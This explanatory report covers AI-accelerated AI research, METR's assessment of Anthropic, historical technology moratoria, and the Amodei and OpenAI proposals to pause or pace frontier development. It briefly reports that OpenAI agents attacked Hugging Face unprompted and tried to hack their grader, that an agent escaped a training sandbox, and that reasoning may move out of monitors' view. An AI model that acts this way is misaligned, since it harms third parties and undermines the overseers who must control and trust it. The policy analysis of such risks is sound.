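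He has a similar answer to the complaint that companies must retrain their models from scratch to benefit from new methods. If AI researchers had made training 10,000 times more efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three. It would use a third of the compute, but the model would still be as good as one trained with the old methods on over 3,000 times the compute of a three-month run.

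The need to run experiments will probably slow some kinds of AI research much more than others, so a company that uses many AIs as researchers might make its models cheaper and easier to use long before it could replace the basic training method. A compute cap would restrict both the AI researchers and their experiments, but a rule that limits only the use of AIs as researchers would achieve less if experiments are the main constraint.

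### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. He takes the hypothesis to mean that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by several orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that AI might reach human-level intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth.

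He gives five reasons for doubt:

- A claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, not just a demonstration that it is possible.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, but in the 2000s it led to less than one. He thinks this comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process, however fast the other steps become.
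- Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

Thorstad also finds little support for the hypothesis in the work of its best-known defenders. David Chalmers assumed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of a field, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

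Nick Bostrom wrote that the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving. His argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, and he cited the steady doubling of computing power under roughly constant effort. But as Thorstad points out, effort was not constant. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain that pace, so Bostrom's version of the argument fails.

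The newer models don't rely on Bostrom's assumption, however. In them, ideas get harder to find, and the outcome depends on whether the growing number of AI researchers makes up for it. Thorstad argues that even a modest fall in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement. But the number of researchers also compounds, and in Davidson's four-paper case it grows faster than productivity falls. Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds only if r is below 1, which the published estimates don't establish.

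His argument from performance measures is weaker than it looks, because a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. In chess, for example, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves its odds by about 78% each year.

Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies to the newer models too. Every estimate of r comes from a short period in which people did nearly all the research, and r could fall once the easier improvements are gone. That is a good reason to doubt an acceleration lasting through many orders of magnitude. But Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not hinder progress much if it goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. The case for a pause doesn't require AI to exceed people as much as people exceed mice, because AI slightly better than the best human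 hackers or virologists could be dangerous enough to justify one.

### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

By 2026 researchers could look for the feedback loop inside AI companies. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, including several about the company itself.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Anthropic (self-reported) |
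| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Employees' estimate of their own productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 times | Anthropic staff (self-reported) |
| Pace of improvement of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data |
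| The same comparison with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | METR |

The figures at the top of the table measure activity, which is weak evidence of progress. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. To measure automation, its researchers sorted the company's model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had taken it over. They used Anthropic's own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. People still supervise the tasks that Claude leads.

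In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR, which read that version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May, finding that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

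METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

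METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of it to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain that share is. If it is right, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The twelvefold gain that employees reported is far larger, but the two figures may be compatible. With λ at 0.5, tripling research effort raises the pace by a factor of only about 1.7, and a faster engineer may still have to wait for experiments. METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence in any case, because they came from informal polls.

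The estimate of 1.9 is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, points out that the tests mostly contain well-specified tasks with easily graded answers. AI may therefore have improved less at messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

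Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it could have shown others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a responsible decision, but readers now have to rely on METR's judgement.

In September, before METR's study, the writer Ramez Naam read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. People may disagree about whether progress is accelerating partly because they could see different models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that a single jump could explain the data from released models, but that the unreleased ones make this explanation hard to defend. It adds that a simple extrapolation puts AI research without people less than a year away, which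 goes well beyond METR's findings. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in control of the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Google DeepMind has made similar claims with less evidence. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent gains in its Gemini models. This is the company's own account, and he gave no figure for the size of the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026) reports that he said on a company podcast that AI agents propose and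 test hypotheses, train experimental models and check the results. It also reports Amodei's view that no AI can yet develop its own successor without people.

A faster pace doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period, though no faster than before. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and people, but no company has tried holding both fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

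AI assistance can change how much progress a delay postpones, even without a self-sustaining loop. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they did before October 2025, halting that improvement for 60 days postpones as much progress as a 120-day halt would have then. If they improve 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, it postpones as much as a 78-day halt would have.

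## How have people tried to hold back a technology, and what do they propose for AI?

Scientists, regulators and voters have held back several technologies they thought dangerous or wrong, for between seven months and half a century. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives human cloning, fracking and much medical research as examples. US regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that people often slow a technology down out of caution, even when it is worth a lot of money. Her list isn't evidence of how often such attempts fail, because she collected only cases where a technology did slow down.

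### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

By the early 1970s, biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for new toxins or DNA from cancer-causing viruses. They worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. Laboratories seem to have complied with the request.

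The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and still ruled out the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents didn't happen. In 1978 researchers got bacteria to produce human insulin, which went on sale in 1982. The moratorium postponed some experiments by months, but it's hard to see any lasting effect on the pace of the field.

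Berg's group made a narrow request, and everyone knew a meeting would follow to decide what came next. There were also few researchers, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly any had a product to sell. Frontier AI companies have investors and paying customers, so they would lose much more by stopping.

### Nuclear power

Restraint had a far larger effect on nuclear power. Early plants followed Wright's law, getting cheaper as companies built more of them. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, this changed around 1970, when regulation and public opposition raised construction costs. Companies then built fewer plants and tried fewer small experimental designs, so they learned less about building plants cheaply and safely.

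AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made US nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. If each doubling of capacity cuts costs by 20%, the industry would have to expand more than a thousandfold to offset that increase. Regulation was probably not the only cause, since other large construction projects also became more expensive. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth.

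Each country made its own choice about nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987 and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, while France kept relying on it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss to the countries that held back at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

Decades of restraint in nuclear power have not led to a burst of cheap reactors, because the industry stopped learning when it stopped building. A pause in AI might create an overhang and then a burst of progress, because chip makers would keep improving their products for other customers and AI companies could keep learning from the models already in use.

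### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits about a thousand times larger by mid-century. No country does it, partly because nobody knows enough about the risks. Most climate scientists oppose research on it, which makes funding hard to get, and environmental groups have campaigned against individual experiments. Opponents can then cite the lack of research as a reason not to use the method, since nobody has shown it to be safe.

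Scientists first proposed the idea in 1974 and treated it as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke with that view. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers grew more than 20-fold within two years. A few people held the research back for 32 years with little effort, but researchers quickly abandoned the norm once a respected scientist rejected it.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which can be much faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought the COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but companies ran none until regulators had approved several vaccines through ordinary trials. AI Impacts mainly blames the incentives of the US ethics boards that review medical research, which date from a 1974 law. People blame a board when someone dies in a trial it approved, but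 rarely for deaths that a trial it rejected would have prevented. AI Impacts' estimates of the lives lost range from many thousands to a million.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

AI Impacts thinks the power of social norms is the lesson most likely to carry over. Drug companies didn't defy the ethics boards even when billions of dollars were at stake, partly because they would have lost their standing in medicine. But AI Impacts also gives several reasons why AI may be harder to restrain:

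- A taboo works best on a young field, and many people have already built careers in AI.
- Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction. They may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a frontier model or updating a search engine.
- The risk from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so stopping most of them removes most of the risk. If a single AI model could endanger the whole world, restraint that works as well as it did for nuclear power would not be enough.
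- Companies may be able to develop dangerous models without selling them to anyone, so limits on use may not slow development.

Profit may matter even more. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* predicts that regulation will stifle AI as it stifled nuclear power. One reader replied that a company can train and sell a model within a year and probably break even a few years later, while a nuclear plant takes much longer to pay off. AI companies can also charge for what they build, whereas most of the benefits in AI Impacts' cases would have gone to the public and not to whoever built the plant or ran the trial. For that reason, AI Impacts isn't sure that its cases involved strong temptation.

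The precedents show that societies can give up very valuable technologies for decades, but not that they can do so when a few companies expect to earn the profits. They also suggest that secret violations are a real danger. AI Impacts mentions the Soviet Union, which secretly continued its biological weapons research.

### Proposals to stop some or all frontier development

The main AI proposals differ in what they would restrict and in what would lift the restriction.

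| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months passing |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
| Draft international agreement from MIRI, November 2025 | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | No date set; possibly decades |
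| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI development | Comprehensive federal rules (but a permanent ban on superintelligence) |
| Susan Rice's US–China freeze, September 2026 | Training and releasing new models | Assurance that AI can't escape human control |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Using a new model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days passing |
| Amodei's pacing rule, November 2026 | Training or using models above set thresholds | Matching progress on safeguards |
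| OpenAI's limits, November 2026 | How far AI may surpass people | Proof of adequate safeguards at each step |

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published the 2023 letter about a week after GPT-4 came out. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wanted companies to use the six-month pause to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't pause. No leading company did. Six months was also a short time to write such rules and get rivals to accept them.

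The institute's 2025 statement, which Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, calls for an open-ended ban on superintelligence, usually understood as AI that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. The ban wouldn't cover other AI, so companies could keep building more capable models until somebody decided that they were getting too close to superintelligence. The short statement doesn't explain how to judge this.

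The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, offers a more precise plan. Its researchers drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and put any sizeable group of AI chips under monitoring. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. With algorithmic progress of about threefold a year, a training run within the limit could match GPT-4 in less than three years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, though inspectors would find this research much harder to detect than chips.

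US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, prefers a freeze negotiated with China, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. She would stop both training and release until the two governments could ensure that leading AI can't overtake human control.

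### From the employees' letter to Amodei's three steps

People inside the AI companies have mostly asked for something milder. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that 1,134 staff signed the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, but they set no limit or date. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Daniel Eth's explanation of the title. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine unless the driver can turn it off.

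Anthropic's position changed over the year. In June 2026 the company published *When AI builds itself*, which described how its models were taking over parts of AI research and suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause development. Scientific American reports that Anthropic named the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. A pause would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic was serious. The same month, Amodei called for compulsory testing of advanced models, going further than President Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

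In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents had also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

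He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, as bank supervisors work inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
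3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei wants these to be either fully verifiable or so limited that a country that broke them would gain no decisive military advantage.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. But according to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators the same access as employees, because both have trade secrets to protect.

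Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verification, because no company can trust its rivals to slow down if nobody can see what happens inside them. The evaluators wouldn't slow AI development by themselves. That would take the other two steps, which Anthropic can't take alone.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's essay of 30 November turned the plan into an outline for US legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) give most of the details:

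1. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, instead of only before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if it found the risk unacceptable, after a defined administrative process.
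3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to each more capable new model. Amodei calls this a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
5. Capabilities could grow only as fast as safeguards. If a model passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, the government could block its training or use.

The waiting period ends on a fixed day whatever anyone learns during it, while the fifth principle has no time limit and depends on evidence. The principle could be much stricter, but only if someone can define the thresholds and what counts as a matching improvement.

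Amodei sees the law as a minimum. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm caused by its negligence. He thinks the US lead over China gives American companies room to be careful. To protect that lead, he would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and have companies guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more closely.

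All of this is compatible with his rejection of a pause, because frontier development as a whole would continue. But pausing and pacing differ less than his essays suggest. If the government blocks a model until its safeguards improve, it has paused that model, and if no company's safeguards are good enough, it has paused all frontier development.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for a law. It plans to try its own 14-day waiting period, which it may lengthen later. It also moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic was still dissatisfied in January. In the meantime, staff found and fixed more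 than 18,000 security issues. Dozens of technical employees have moved to alignment, security and monitoring work, and InfoCom reports that over 100 more will follow.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. The company had already told investors in October that it would delay the run by more than a month. It also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, just before its shares went on sale. The author accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

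The releases don't contradict Amodei, who never promised to stop them. The pace of progress depends more on how Anthropic used its chips during the six weeks. If researchers used the chips to experiment with better methods, the company lost less progress than the date suggests.

OpenAI stopped more of its work, though for different reasons. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Constantin adds that this happened after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explains that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects after the Hugging Face attack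 so that engineers could work on security.

These pauses were reactions to accidents, and OpenAI could choose for itself when to resume. But they show that a leading company can halt its most advanced work and survive, at what Altman and Brockman call "a real competitive cost".

According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn and said they meant to slow the pace rather than stop.

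### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They think even perfectly aligned AI would need such limits, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

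OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year. The new proposal is closer to a ceiling that society can raise, and it does not limit how fast companies may approach it.

A ceiling needs a measure of height, and OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

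perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity is easy to measure, and companies' scores are comparable if they all use the same text and count words the same way. OpenAI has published its own scores. But perplexity has weaknesses as a basis for legal thresholds. No model can predict text perfectly, so scores approach a floor, and a small improvement near the floor may accompany a large gain in ability. Perplexity also reflects little of what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which accounts for many of the recent gains in reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity.

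OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Brockman has warned that this may stop working as models do more of their computation without writing it down. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress at first, and the question of how much smarter than people AI should be to come later. Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen if one did not.

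### Objections to slowing down

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also wrote that only China would be happy about a slowdown. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. Chinese state media also criticised Amodei's plan. They described it as a response to Chinese competition, and China Daily complained that a safety framework without China is hardly global. Both complaints were predictable, since Amodei wants to slow China and also to reach agreements with it.

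Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones, and that whoever has the strongest model in a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, thinks privately coordinated slowdowns would lock in the leaders' advantage in compute, money and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller companies might have to close or sell themselves to larger ones.

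Whether this is right depends on the rule. If every company had to stop where it was, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind, but if the rule applied only to models more capable than today's best, the institute could catch up while the leaders waited. For a similar reason, OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have exempted models below a high threshold from licences and audits. A threshold wouldn't remove Frosst's concern about the leaders' advantages in compute and money, though they have those without a pause too.

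On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of all paying users. Huamani (2026) explains their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his first essay appeared. The plaintiffs consider this an illegal agreement among competitors that makes subscriptions less valuable, and they say it began with the July letter. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

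Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that companies could start without one. Public statements of support for an essay may not amount to an agreement, and a court has yet to decide. But the suit gives companies a reason to avoid joint limits even if they want them. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

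### Critics who find the plans too weak

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Eli Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models one by one because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Common Dreams reports these criticisms along with Casar's demand for a ban.

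Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He thinks a company that wants to game a risk report probably can, and he notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and kept another as its real policy. He also thinks Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if that belief were wrong. Amodei's main argument against a pause is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants to know whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. He presumes Amodei wouldn't, in which case competition with China isn't Amodei's only reason for opposing a pause.

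Westover and Sheffield's objection seems the most serious, because it applies equally to Amodei's fifth principle and to OpenAI's thresholds. Both depend on tests that can detect when a model has become dangerous. If the tests miss an ability, or a model jumps well past a threshold between tests, the rule allows what it was meant to prevent. A waiting period or a compute cap avoids this weakness because it applies whatever the tests find, but it also holds back harmless models.

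Some critics distrust Anthropic more than they distrust the proposal. Hot Air argues that the outside evaluators belong to a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company would in effect be regulating its rivals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the November essay but points to Anthropic's lobbying. The only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

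## If AI progress will slow by itself, is a pause needed?

Some people who doubt the need for a pause think that AI will slow down anyway. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI research brings diminishing returns, and the money, chips, electricity and data behind it will run short.
2. AI will therefore level off, or advance slowly enough for society to adapt.
3. A deliberate pause would therefore bring costs but no extra safety.

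Few people defend all three steps together. The post *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* states the first step most boldly: "Every single research field in human history has reached diminishing returns". It uses this claim to answer fears of runaway self-improvement. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that inputs will also run short. It cites Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

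Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, expects AI companies to slow down without being told to. He says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that it makes economic sense for them to advance only "at the pace at which the market can absorb it".

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the third step. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But their case doesn't depend on slow progress alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that slow adoption supports their forecast for jobs, while their answer to misuse is resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Evidence of fast progress wouldn't refute their argument that attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands are brittle because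 they rely on a single chokepoint.

### Diminishing returns while effort grows

The claim about research fields is roughly true, but growing effort can make up for it, as it did in chips, and AI companies have expanded much faster than chip makers did. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, and the total compute for training and running AI triples every year. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.)

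The electricity figure seems to assume present methods and chips. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and chips double their energy efficiency every two and a half years. After six years, the same training would need nearly 4,000 times less electricity, or about 0.13% of what the world generates now. Nobody knows whether reinforcement learning will improve that quickly, but the electricity figure doesn't show that further progress is physically impossible.

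### A plateau in the wrong place

A plateau in AI capabilities would make a pause unnecessary only if it came before AI became dangerous, and AI may plateau at different levels of ability in different kinds of work.

80,000 Hours considers the best argument against rapid progress to be that AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks, including much of mathematics and programming, but stay poor at long, messy ones. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check the answer, which isn't possible for tasks like setting a business strategy. AI would remain a tool, and people would remain the bottleneck. Once companies had automated the checkable tasks, AI revenue would stop growing and investment would dry up.

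This future is plausible, but it isn't safe. Breaking into a computer system is a clearly defined task whose result a computer can check. AI models have already found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades, and OpenAI's agents used such skills against Hugging Face. If AI levelled off at its present abilities, those skills would remain. A pause wouldn't remove them either, but it would give defenders time before the next improvement. Someone who expects a plateau therefore still has to assess the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control separately.

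### A slow economy beside a fast frontier

The evidence for slow adoption is stronger. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI for at least one business function in 2025, but in almost every function fewer than 10% used AI agents. In August 2025, generative AI accounted for 5.7% of US working hours.

Frontier AI still advanced quickly. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* notes that OpenAI claims to have answered 377 open questions in mathematics, in 722 manuscripts, but that the chatbot at the author's bank can't sort out a funds transfer. So society may have decades to adapt to AI in banking, but much less time to adapt to hackers using AI.

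Selland's economic argument also looks doubtful. Frontier AI revenue growth sped up from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 (as of September), according to 80,000 Hours. However, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the best models.

The need to learn from real-world use might slow AI development. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan argues that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from their mistakes, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. This limits products that work among people, but a model can practise programming or hacking entirely on computers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both strict speed limits and the expectation of slow adoption. In Epoch AI's *AI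 in 2040*, one speaker says AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast", without the obstacles people expected.

A pause could still be worthwhile even if AI were about to level off. Sceptics who think better models are unlikely can't also object that a pause would sacrifice those models' great benefits. A rule that applied only above a dangerous threshold would restrict even less, because no model would reach it. Sceptics can still object to the burden of inspections, or to the power such rules give governments and leading companies.

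### The record of predicted plateaus

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. GPT-4 could easily answer a question about this, as 80,000 Hours recounts.

The best-known reports of a plateau in AI progress came in November 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that adding data and computing power no longer improved language models as much. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, called the idea that scaling would turn these models into AGI "just a fantasy". Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face thought the "bigger is better" approach was reaching its limit. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "there is no wall".

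By then OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4 had done little better than guessing in 2023, but o1 scored 70%, about as well as experts in each field. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that its next model, o3, could solve a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that earlier AI models had almost always failed to solve. Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours writer predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all the problems in even its hardest tier.

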